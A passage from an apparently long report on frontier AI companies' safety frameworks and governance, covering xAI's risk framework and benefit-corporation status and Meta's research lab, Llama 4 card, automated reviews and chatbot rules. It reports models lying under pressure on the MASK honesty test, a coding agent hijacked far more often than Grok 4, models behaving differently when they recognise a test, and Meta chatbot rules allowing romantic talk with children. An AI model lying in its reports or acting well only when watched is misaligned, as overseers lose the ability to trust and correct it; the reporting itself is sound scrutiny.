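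The first reason is weaker. In the same card, xAI wrote that people could use the model for general chat, so it had run most of Grok 4's safety tests on it. A coding model also works as an agent, reading files and running commands with less supervision than a chatbot gets. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that this makes loss of control a greater worry, and I think she is right. Someone who leaves a model to change their code depends on its reports of what it did. Attackers also succeeded in hijacking the coding model about 13 times as often as Grok 4, yet xAI still described the coding model as robust to such attacks.

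xAI had a better defence that it did not use. At the end of the framework it had written that, for some types of release, the benefits might outweigh the risks shown by one benchmark. A cheap coding tool might qualify. But the card makes no such argument and does not weigh any benefits. The draft had also contained a stricter sentence just before this exception, under which safeguards were adequate "only if" the model stayed within the stated limits. xAI had removed it from the final version. The company therefore broke the numerical rule, though it could have claimed that the framework as a whole allowed the release.

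Later models stayed close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives Grok 4 Fast a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. Microsoft advises enabling reasoning, which implies that customers could turn it off. If so, xAI had a second product over its own limit. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was under the limit, at 49%.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

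Zach Stein-Perlman, who criticized the British lawmakers' letter, published a long critique of the framework on AI Lab Watch. He called the framework "profoundly unserious".

His main objection was that MASK has almost nothing to do with loss of control, where the worry is a model that pursues its own goals and resists correction. In MASK, the model lies because its instructions push it to, as with the zoo's marketing job. A bad score may just mean that the model is too obedient to whoever writes its instructions, which is close to the opposite problem. A model that was hiding its goals would have good reason to behave well on a test. xAI partly concedes this in the framework, warning that a model may act differently if it recognises a test.

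It was reasonable for xAI to run MASK, although a pass is very weak evidence that a model is safe to release. Ren and colleagues found that models whose stated preferences favour honesty tend to lie less on the test, so it seems to measure something broader than obedience. Honesty also matters for control, since people cannot supervise a model that gives them false reports.

Stein-Perlman also thought a limit of 50% was far too high, and the documents support him. Eight of the ten models in Ren and colleagues' main comparison were already below 50%, and the lowest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was at 26.6%. Only DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's own Grok 2 would have exceeded the limit. The number comes from the February draft, where xAI had put "e.g. <50%" as a placeholder. xAI adopted it as the rule six months later without explaining why.

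Stein-Perlman found xAI's claim about security "not credible". In the draft, xAI had said it intended to protect its models well enough to stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state. In the final framework, it said it had already done so, without describing an audit or a test. The claim was certainly unsupported, but it is harder to show that it was false. Stein-Perlman pointed to reports that xAI had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations, and to Musk's statement that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. The exposed conversations reveal little about how well xAI guarded its models. The engineer's taking the code is better evidence, if Musk was right, because a determined thief could bribe or recruit an employee.

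xAI had also changed the Grok 4 card after publishing it. According to Stein-Perlman, the first version named UK AISI as an outside tester and summarised its findings in a paragraph that he copied. UK AISI had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other frontier models. It also found that Grok 4 performed worse than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. Within two days xAI removed the paragraph and the institute's name without announcing the change.

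The current card fits his account. It still relies on "third-party testing" for its reassuring conclusion about hacking but does not name the tester, and it is still dated 20 August. Nobody has publicly explained the edit. UK AISI may have objected to the wording or to being named, in which case xAI did little wrong beyond keeping quiet about it. Either way, the edit removed the document's only independent finding about weapons. Under the Seoul commitments, xAI had promised to explain how governments and other outsiders help assess its models, and the edited card gives less of this information than the original.

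Stein-Perlman also doubted the card's refusal figures. He reported that Grok 4 still answered a plainly dangerous chemistry question a week after the card was published, though it had stopped by the time he published the longer version of his critique. His report and the card's figures could both be accurate, because the harmful requests in xAI's test all showed clear criminal intent, which makes them the easiest kind to refuse.

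He overstated his case when he wrote that the draft had contained thresholds for test results and the final policy did not. xAI had dropped all the draft's example limits on dangerous capabilities, but it kept the threshold on MASK and added one on restricted questions. Both were firm numbers, while the draft had given only examples.

xAI had not replied when Stein-Perlman published the longer version, about two weeks after the framework came out, and he had heard no one disagree with him. He did find some things to like. He thought the limit on restricted questions was on the right track, and that the section on transparency was "better than nothing", particularly a plan to assess how much of xAI's own code its models were writing. A company can use such a figure to judge how far AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted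 xAI that December among twelve companies with a published policy. Twenty had made the Seoul promise by then, so at least eight of them had published less than xAI.

### How xAI dropped both rules

xAI (2025) revised the framework on 30 December, renaming it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and adapting it to a new Californian law. Both numerical rules survived, as did the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh a bad result. xAI added a review of catastrophic risks before it uses a model widely inside the company, which met one of Stein-Perlman's smaller complaints. It also named some of its security measures, including encryption of the files that make up a trained model.

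The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 dropped both numerical rules, added large-scale manipulation to the risks xAI assesses, and borrowed much of its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers (xAI, 2026). xAI now promises to release a model only if it has determined that the risks are "acceptable", with a margin for safety. It refers to tiers of risk but does not publish the boundaries between them.

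Parts of the new version are stricter. xAI must complete its evaluations before a public release and carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year, and it has removed the exception for beneficial releases. It cites a recognised American security standard and outside evaluations of its security controls, and no longer claims that its measures are enough to stop a motivated thief. But xAI removed the section on transparency, including the plan to assess internal AI use that Stein-Perlman had welcomed.

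xAI does not seem to have dropped the MASK rule to let a failing model through. Grok 4.20 had scored 27% in April, comfortably within the limit. The tests on which its models looked worse never had a limit. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the success rate for hijacking was 33%, higher than for the coding model. In August 2025 xAI had planned to add limits on other tests, but it never did so in the later versions of the framework.

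The change makes another case like Grok Code Fast 1 much harder to prove. In August 2025, critics could show that the model exceeded xAI's limit because xAI had published both the limit and the score. Under the 2026 framework, xAI decides what is acceptable after seeing the results, and an outsider who disagrees has no published limit to cite.

### Who is responsible for the framework

In the February 2025 draft, xAI planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. The final framework mentioned risk owners but not their areas. In December xAI assigned them to audit whether the company followed the framework. The June 2026 version still mentions them, but its governance section names no person, post or committee, so the public does not know who decides whether a risk is acceptable.

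Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February 2026, about a week after SpaceX bought xAI, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). xAI had lost another co-founder and at least six other researchers within a few weeks. On 11 February, Musk reorganised the company into four areas, none of them for safety: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and a project to build a software company run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Safety staff may well work inside those four areas, but Musk did not announce who would replace Ba in leading safety.

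xAI probably had only a few safety staff, as Stein-Perlman had written in 2025. Before SpaceX's stock market listing in 2026, a group that included former OpenAI employees warned investors about xAI's safety record. Their letter cited reporting that only "two or three" people at xAI worked on safety in January, according to AI Directory. If that is right, xAI had about as many safety staff as the number of risk owners it had once planned to appoint. The figure is second-hand, and an organisation that campaigns for better safety practices co-wrote the letter, according to Encode, but SpaceX and xAI did not immediately dispute it.

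A former engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank claimed in a June 2026 lawsuit that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), names him as Devin Kim and says he left in September 2025. Kim says he had repeatedly criticised xAI for failing to put safety first in developing Grok. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented. If his allegations are true, xAI fired him within weeks of publishing a framework that promised to protect employees who reported breaches of it.

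In May 2026 xAI agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had them. The arrangement is voluntary and does not give the centre control over xAI's framework.

xAI issued the June framework under the name xAI LLC. By October, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) gave the company that provides Grok as SpaceXAI LLC, trading as SpaceXSI. This is probably the same business under a new name, in which case it inherits the framework, but the terms do not identify anyone responsible for carrying it out.

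## xAI's end to its benefit-corporation status

On 25 August 2025, five days after xAI published its final safety framework, CNBC reported that the company had quietly ended its status as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public benefit as well as to its shareholders. Musk had set up xAI with this status in Nevada in 2023, and state records showed that the company had ended it in May 2024. CNBC thought that even Musk's lawyer seemed unaware of the change, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

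In Nevada, benefit-corporation status is only a slightly firmer commitment than the voluntary Seoul promises, even though it is a matter of law.

### What Nevada law requires

The rules are in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026). Every section dates from 2013, so the same rules applied to xAI.

A benefit corporation must identify itself as one in its charter and on its share certificates. It must also have the purpose of creating "general public benefit", meaning a material positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. The charter may add a specific benefit, such as improving health or advancing knowledge, and safe AI would probably have qualified. But The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes a purpose for xAI that is just the statute's general definition and contains no specific commitment about AI.

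Directors must consider how their decisions affect:

- shareholders;
- the workforce, including that of suppliers;
- customers, as beneficiaries of the company's public purpose;
- the community and society;
- the local and global environment;
- the company's own short-term and long-term interests;
- its ability to achieve its public purpose.

Directors don't have to put any of these considerations first, unless the company has announced that a specific benefit takes priority. A board could therefore discuss the danger of releasing a model, decide that the revenue mattered more and still comply with the law. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and they don't have to pay damages if the company produces no public benefit.

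Every year the company must send its shareholders a benefit report and post it on its website, though it may leave out confidential business information. The report covers what the company did for the public and what hindered it, and the board must state whether the company failed in any material respect. The company must also assess its overall social and environmental performance against a standard written by an independent organisation. That organisation must have no material financial ties to the company and publish its criteria, how it weights them and who funds it.

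Nevada required xAI to be assessed against an outside standard, but the company could do the assessment itself under the statute, which expressly requires no audit. The Decoder wrongly reported that an outsider had to assess xAI each year.

The company or one of its directors can sue over a breach of these duties. So can a shareholder with at least 2% of a class of shares, or investors with at least 5% of a parent company. The company's charter or bylaws can extend the right to sue to other people, but the statute itself does not give it to customers, neighbours or public officials. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups* criticised this limit on who can sue while xAI was still a benefit corporation.

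A company that loses in court owes no damages for failing to create a public benefit. If it had no justification for breaking the rules, the court may order it to pay the plaintiff's legal costs and other reasonable expenses. The chapter provides for no other award, though a judge might still be able to order a company to publish a missing report.

A company ends the status by deleting the statement that it is a benefit corporation from its charter. Holders of two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares must approve, including classes that normally cannot vote. The chapter does not require a regulator's consent or a public announcement.

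### Fifteen months of mistaken descriptions

TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status* reports that xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024, twelve days before the British government named it among the companies making the Seoul commitments. Those commitments don't depend on a company's legal form, so xAI didn't break any of them by making the change.

| Date | Event |
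|---|---|
| 2023 | Musk sets up xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation |
| By 9 May 2024 | xAI ends the status |
| 21 May 2024 | The British government names xAI among the Seoul signatories |
| 28 March 2025 | xAI's purchase of X takes effect |
| 9 April 2025 | OpenAI calls xAI a benefit corporation in a court filing |
| May 2025 | Musk's lawyer does the same |
| 25 August 2025 | CNBC reports that the status ended in 2024 |
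| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX's purchase of xAI takes effect |

If xAI followed the statute, its shareholders had a vote on the change and must have known about it. Anyone else could have found it in Nevada's records, but hardly anyone looked. In January 2025, Naked Capitalism's *How Is It That xAI's (Naïve) Grok Does Not Reveal that xAI* (2025) asked why the chatbot did not mention its maker's benefit status. xAI had already ended that status, so the omission was correct, though probably by accident.

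OpenAI (2025) made the same mistake in April, in counterclaims against Musk and xAI, and an Associated Press article in Fortune (2025) repeated it on 5 May. Later that month Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called xAI "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk" in a court filing. Toberoff's error is the most surprising, because his client ran the company. Musk's lawyers had been amending the complaint against OpenAI since November 2024, so he may have copied an old description.

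Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that uses the courts to try to make AI and biotechnology safer, found the records behind CNBC's report. It accused xAI of using its benefit-corporation status for publicity and then abandoning it, according to a news video on Dailymotion. LASST is not a neutral observer, since it filed a brief against xAI in 2026 in a dispute over a California law on AI training data (S.T.O.P., *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). But its main claim about xAI's status rests on state records.

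### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission when xAI dropped its benefit status. He later withdrew that case and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024, which xAI joined as a plaintiff in November. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) described the original OpenAI as "an independent charity committed to safety and transparency". *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026) said his purpose was to keep a public charity from being subordinated to private interests. Critics saw a contradiction, because xAI had given up its own legal commitment to the public and had not been open about it.

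OpenAI's restructuring and xAI's end to its benefit-corporation status differ in law. OpenAI began as a charity and took donations, including $38 million from Musk by his own account. State attorneys general can step in to protect a charity's purpose. Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for more than a year and secured changes to it before declaring she had no objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). xAI's investors, by contrast, bought shares and had a vote on its legal form. Musk could therefore object to OpenAI's conversion and approve of xAI's without contradicting himself on the law.

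Musk made a similar argument at the trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, although he was not asked about xAI's benefit status. William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk replied that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He said he objected only to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit AI company, which was "having your cake and eating it too", and not to for-profit AI companies as such. The next day he affirmed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit and that he considered them "socially beneficial", according to Ortutay's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). SpaceX owned xAI by then.

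This is the closest thing to a reply from Musk. Neither he nor xAI appears to have publicly explained why the company dropped the status or why it did not announce the change.

Musk's testimony makes xAI's lack of explanation more awkward. If the profit motive makes AI more dangerous, a legal duty to consider the public is one of the few checks on a for-profit company. xAI had that duty, however weak, and gave it up. OpenAI did the opposite during the case, and by the time of the trial its business was a benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion.

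Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that their client, despite the risks, was creating a company "in the exact same space". But she barred both sides from arguing about AI's dangers to humanity, since the trial was not about them. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and it has no bearing on whether xAI was right to end its benefit-corporation status.

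### How much the public lost

xAI never published a benefit report, but this is a smaller failing than it sounds. The statute gives a company 120 days after the end of its fiscal year, or until it sends shareholders another annual report. If xAI's fiscal year matched the calendar year, its first report was due by 29 April 2024, ten days before the recorded end of the status. It therefore missed one report at most. The closeness of the dates is suggestive, but xAI had little reason to fear a report that it could write itself and that nobody had to audit.

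The report would probably not have revealed much about AI safety either. Nevada requires it to assess the company's overall social and environmental performance against a standard, but that standard need not include tests of whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon. The board could have added such results voluntarily, but it could also publish them in a model card whether or not xAI was a benefit corporation.

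CNBC pointed to a possible environmental effect of the change. A month after dropping the status, xAI began using dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, and the pollution controls that it and its supplier had promised were not in place by August 2025. As a benefit corporation, xAI would have had to consider the local community and the environment before installing the turbines, but it could still have installed them. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was able to sue xAI over the turbines under the Clean Air Act. It could not have sued under the benefit-corporation statute unless xAI's charter or bylaws gave it that right.

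The best argument that the change mattered is that benefit-corporation status protects directors who consider the public interest. If xAI's board had wanted to hold back Grok 4 for six weeks until its model card was ready, an investor might have accused the directors of throwing away revenue. Directors of a benefit corporation could reply that, by statute, creating public benefit is in the company's best interests, and that considering the public does not breach their ordinary duties. This defense could help cautious directors even if no outsider can force a reckless board to change course.

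Directors of ordinary Nevada companies already have some of the same protection, though. Under the statute, a benefit corporation's duties add to directors' existing ability to consider wider interests and do not imply that directors of other companies must behave differently. So when xAI dropped the status, its directors lost a clear legal defence for putting safety first, but they did not acquire a duty to put profit first. There is no public sign that any xAI director had tried to use the defence.

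ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) identifies a more basic problem: boards face strong pressure from investors, and nobody in an ordinary company can effectively enforce a social purpose. OpenAI tried to solve this by giving a separate nonprofit power over its board, and Anthropic by giving that power to a trust. xAI is not known to have had anything similar. The shareholders best placed to enforce its public purpose could also vote to abolish it.

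The secrecy probably mattered more than the change itself. A status with so little legal force mainly helps a company's reputation, and xAI kept that benefit for more than 15 months after giving up the duty. People deciding whether to work for xAI or trust its products could reasonably have believed that its directors had to consider the public. An announcement in May 2024 would have corrected that belief and prompted questions about the company's reasons just before the Seoul summit. It would have done xAI little harm unless the company expected its answers to look bad.

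### xAI's legal position since the mergers

xAI did not restore the status after it bought X in March 2025, according to TipRanks. It has since become part of a much larger company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, dates its acquisition of X.AI Holdings to 2 February 2026. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, a merger that ended the status would have needed the same two-thirds vote from every class of shares. By dropping it in 2024, the company had already removed that obstacle.

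Musk controls SpaceX, a Texas corporation. Its class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and Musk holds enough of them to decide those elections. Public investors can buy class A shares, which carry one vote each.

The AI business seems to have stopped being a corporation. Nevada records list SpaceX as the "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, a term used for limited liability companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. The business also now appears in court as xAI LLC. Nevada's benefit status is open only to corporations, so a limited liability company would have to convert to regain the status. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported in July that the business had changed its name to SpaceXAI, but the new name does not affect this requirement.

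Even if xAI had kept its benefit status through the merger, almost nobody outside the company could have enforced it. SpaceX would have held xAI's shares, so an outside investor without special rights under xAI's charter or bylaws would have needed 5% of SpaceX to sue. At the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation, that stake would have cost about $62.5 billion.

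## Meta's research lab, staff departures and safety review

Meta lost many of its best-known AI researchers between 2022 and 2025, and some critics cited the departures as further evidence that AI companies were neglecting safety. The researchers mostly gave other reasons for leaving, such as losing the freedom to choose their own projects. Better evidence about Meta's safety checks comes from the Llama 4 model card, the company's plan to automate most of its product risk reviews, and its chatbot rules, which allowed romantic conversations with children.

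### How FAIR lost its standing

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded the lab now called FAIR, for Fundamental AI Research, in December 2013. Its mission was to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all". Researchers published their findings and had unusual freedom to choose their projects. One who left in 2021 recalled that researchers could pitch a project to their manager, in an area such as robotics or speech recognition, and just do it. Some of the work was still used in Facebook, to help tag photos and find extremist posts.

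Goldman (2025), in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*, spoke to seven former Meta employees about FAIR, the company's AI research lab. In 2022 Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and many researchers left. FAIR won back some prestige in February 2023 with Llama, the first freely available model that could rival those of OpenAI and Google. But more than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors had left within six months, while FAIR was fighting another Meta team for computing power.

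In January 2024 Meta combined FAIR and GenAI, its generative AI product team, into one group. A former FAIR leader called this a "blow". FAIR had built the first two versions of Llama, but GenAI took over the later ones. Former employees also told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the product teams. Meta would neither confirm nor deny this.

Joelle Pineau, who had run Meta's AI research since 2023, announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May. ABC News' *Meta's head of AI research stepping down* quotes her post, in which she wrote that it was time to "create space for others to pursue the work". Meta's GenAI group released Llama 4 four days after her announcement.

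One former employee told Goldman that the lab had been "dying a slow death". LeCun, who was running FAIR until Meta found a successor to Pineau, instead called it "a new beginning". He argued that because GenAI now handled products, FAIR could return to its long-term goal of building machines that understand the world, reason and plan. Meta said it was still strongly committed to FAIR. LeCun's argument was reasonable as long as the lab kept its staff and computers.

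Some people who had worked there were not sorry. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR, thought the lab had enjoyed a "honeymoon period" and that a return to building products was natural. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer, said it would be great if FAIR disappeared, because companies that want fundamental research should give universities the money without conditions.

Later events have supported the pessimists. In June 2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams, including FAIR, into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, headed by Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, some of them at FAIR, but spared the new team building its next flagship models. FAIR still exists, but in November LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year to pursue his research programme at a company of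 his own.

### Whether the departures were about safety

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said that safety had taken a back seat to products. The former employees in Goldman's article similarly complained that Meta had put products ahead of research. They wanted more computing power and more exploratory work, and none of them is quoted as saying that Meta released dangerous models or ignored warnings. Pineau did not mention safety either. LeCun is even less likely to protest over safety, because he has long dismissed warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe and doubts that today's language models will ever reach human-level intelligence.

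FAIR was also a research lab rather than a safety department. Goldman's account does not suggest that FAIR could stop GenAI from releasing a model, so FAIR's decline did not remove such a check.

The decline of open research can still leave the public less informed about safety. Meta's paper *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) assessed the Llama 3 models for eight kinds of cybersecurity risk, including automated social engineering and autonomous hacking. Other researchers could check the methods and run the tests on their own models. For Llama 4, the European Open Source AI Index found a model card and a web page with a general introduction, but no paper. A company that stops publishing papers about its models will probably disclose less about their risks too.

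In May 2025, CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals, some of whom had worked at the companies they discussed. They described Meta, Google and OpenAI as putting products ahead of research and cutting safety testing short to release models sooner. James White of CalypsoAI, a security company that audits popular models, said newer models were better but also easier to trick into doing harm.

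The companies had already answered similar complaints. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a safety report because it was not a frontier model. Meta told Goldman that having FAIR and GenAI work closely together allowed "faster decision-making", which is unlikely to reassure people worried about haste.

CNBC's interviews deserve some weight as evidence of schedule pressure, because former employees can see pressure that outsiders can't. They are weaker evidence that any particular test was too short. Neither Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Meta's model card for Llama 4 recorded how long the safety tests took. The change CNBC's sources described at Meta was mainly the one Goldman had reported a month earlier, that FAIR was losing out to GenAI.

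### Llama 4's model card

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, eleven days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the weights (the files that make up a trained model) and run the models on their own computers.

The model card covers three "critical" risks, according to the lightly reworded copy in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*:

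- **Weapons.** Meta ran tests, some of them designed by experts, of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack.
- **Child safety.** A team of experts assessed whether the model could produce output that put children at risk, and Meta used their findings to train it further.
- **Cyberattacks.** Meta worked out which abilities a model would need to automate an attack, then set Llama 4 and rival models challenges that tested for them.

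Meta published no scores for any of these. For cyberattacks it did give a conclusion, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". It gave no conclusion for weapons. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with a chemical attack, but not what it found. Stanford CRFM also found no disclosure of whether anyone outside Meta had evaluated the model before its release.

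Meta did publish numbers on another sensitive subject, politics. In its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta reported that refusals to discuss contested political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%. It also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate comparable to Grok's. Political refusal rates carry little risk, whereas detailed weapons results might help an attacker. But Meta could have stated the overall weapons result in one sentence, as it had for hacking, without helping an attacker.

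Whether the card broke a promise depends on which models each promise covered. Llama 4 Maverick was probably not advanced enough to fall under the Seoul commitments. It scored 69.8% on a test of very hard science questions, compared with the 84.0% that Google reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The White House promise is harder to rule out. It required Meta to publish a report on Maverick's dangerous-capability tests if "frontier" means the frontier as of July 2023, but not if the frontier moves with time.

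Meta generally answers questions about transparency by saying that it releases its models openly, so outsiders can test them. This is an advantage because anyone with enough computing power could download and examine Llama 4, while researchers who doubted Google's claims about Gemini could not do the same with that model.

Outsiders can only start testing Llama 4 after its release, when Meta can no longer take it back. If Google finds a dangerous flaw in Gemini, it can change the model or cut off access, but copies of Llama 4 stay on other people's computers. Meta also offered filters, such as Llama Guard, which checks a model's inputs and outputs, and told developers they should use them. Someone who downloads the model to do harm can leave the filters out. Test results from before the release are therefore more important for an open model than for a closed one.

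The launch gave people another reason to want independent results. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Meta said the score belonged to "an experimental chat version". Goldman reported that researchers criticised the launch as rushed and suspected Meta of inflating its performance figures. The public was also relying on Meta's word for the safety tests, although this criticism did not concern weapons.

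### The Frontier AI Framework

Two months before Llama 4, Meta had published a fuller account of how it planned to handle the worst risks. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) is dated 3 February, in time for the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended Meta for keeping that promise.

Meta began with the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, in hacking and in chemical and biological weapons. For each one it wrote "threat scenarios", descriptions of how someone might use a model to bring the catastrophe about. One of the hacking scenarios is a fully automated break-in at a large company with up-to-date defences. Meta then tests whether a model has the skills the scenario needs, and assigns it one of three levels:

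- **Moderate.** The model would not significantly help anyone carry out a scenario. Meta can release it.
- **High.** The model would help significantly but would not make a scenario possible. Meta must not release it until safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards cannot fix this for the planned release. Meta must stop development.

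The rule for critical models was stronger than many people expected from a company that gives its models away, but it was also hard to trigger. The Center for AI Policy objected that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. If a rival's model can already help someone carry out the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model enables nothing unique. If several companies reasoned this way, each could cite the others' models. OpenAI's clause about competitors' releases, added that April, raised the same problem.

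Meta could also change its threshold after a model had reached it. If a model seemed to make a scenario possible, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again. There is a sensible reason for this, since a model that can complete one step of an attack has not necessarily made the whole attack possible. But Meta would be changing the rule at a time when following it had become expensive.

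Meta admitted in a footnote that the science of testing was not yet good enough to quantify how much a model helps an attacker, so senior managers made the final judgement. xAI set numerical limits in its framework that August and soon exceeded one of them. Outsiders could not catch Meta in the same way because it had set no numerical limits, and the Llama 4 card did not disclose which of the three levels Meta had assigned to the model.

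The Center for AI Policy also found the framework's scope too narrow, because Meta considered only what people might do with a model and not what an AI agent might do by itself.

### Automating the product reviews

The framework covers only catastrophes. For everything else, Meta relied on staff who reviewed new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or violent content. The reviewers had to approve an update before product teams could launch it to billions of users.

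On 31 May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. They had obtained internal documents that described the new process:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases an AI system gives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them.
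3. The team itself checks that it has met those requirements, and launches.

People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk or those where the team wanted more advice.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The 90% figure is consistent with this, because most changes to a social media app are small. Reviewers who spend less time on small changes also have more time for the rest. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could cut duplicated work if people oversaw it.

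The documents show that Meta was also considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. This is harder to reconcile with Meta's statement, because none of these areas sounds low-risk. Meta may have decided against automating some of them.

The new process also gives a great deal of responsibility to product teams, which have the least reason to slow down. A team describes its own project to the AI system and usually decides whether to ask for a human reviewer. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. According to the reporters, Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant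 risks". A team that fails to notice a risk will leave it out of the questionnaire, and the AI system may then miss it too.

Meta's users in the European Union may be less affected, because the company's Irish headquarters kept control of product and data decisions there. EU law requires Meta to police its platforms more strictly. In October, the same week it cut 600 jobs in its AI division, Meta also cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

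This bears much more directly on safety than FAIR's decline does, because the people who lost influence were those whose job was to object. However, these reviews do not test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and NPR's documents do not show that Meta weakened the tests that do.

### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document also allowed them to produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

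"GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. The document states that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved it, according to a Reuters story carried by Global News.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and said such conversations should never have been allowed. That is the right position, but it does not explain how the error got past three departments and an ethicist. The reviewers may have missed a few lines in a very long document, or they may have read and accepted them, which would be far worse.

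In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Meta hand over every draft and final version of its chatbot rules by 19 September, and say who had approved them and how long they had been in effect. Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to The Decoder (2025). Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for their Reuters reporting on Meta. The Pulitzer Prizes, in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, commended the reporting for exposing, among other things, the company's willingness to subject children to AI manipulation.

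The case complicates the complaint about automated reviews because human reviewers had approved these rules. Keeping people in the process therefore does not guarantee a good decision.

The leak of Meta's chatbot rules also exposes a weakness in safety reports. In the Llama 4 card, Meta had listed child safety as a critical risk and described the experts who tested for it. But testers need a standard for what counts as a bad answer, and if they used Meta's own rules, a chatbot could have flirted with a child and passed. A published score would not have revealed this, because outsiders can't interpret a high compliance rate without seeing the rules, and they saw Meta's only because of the leak.

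### Muse Spark and the revised framework

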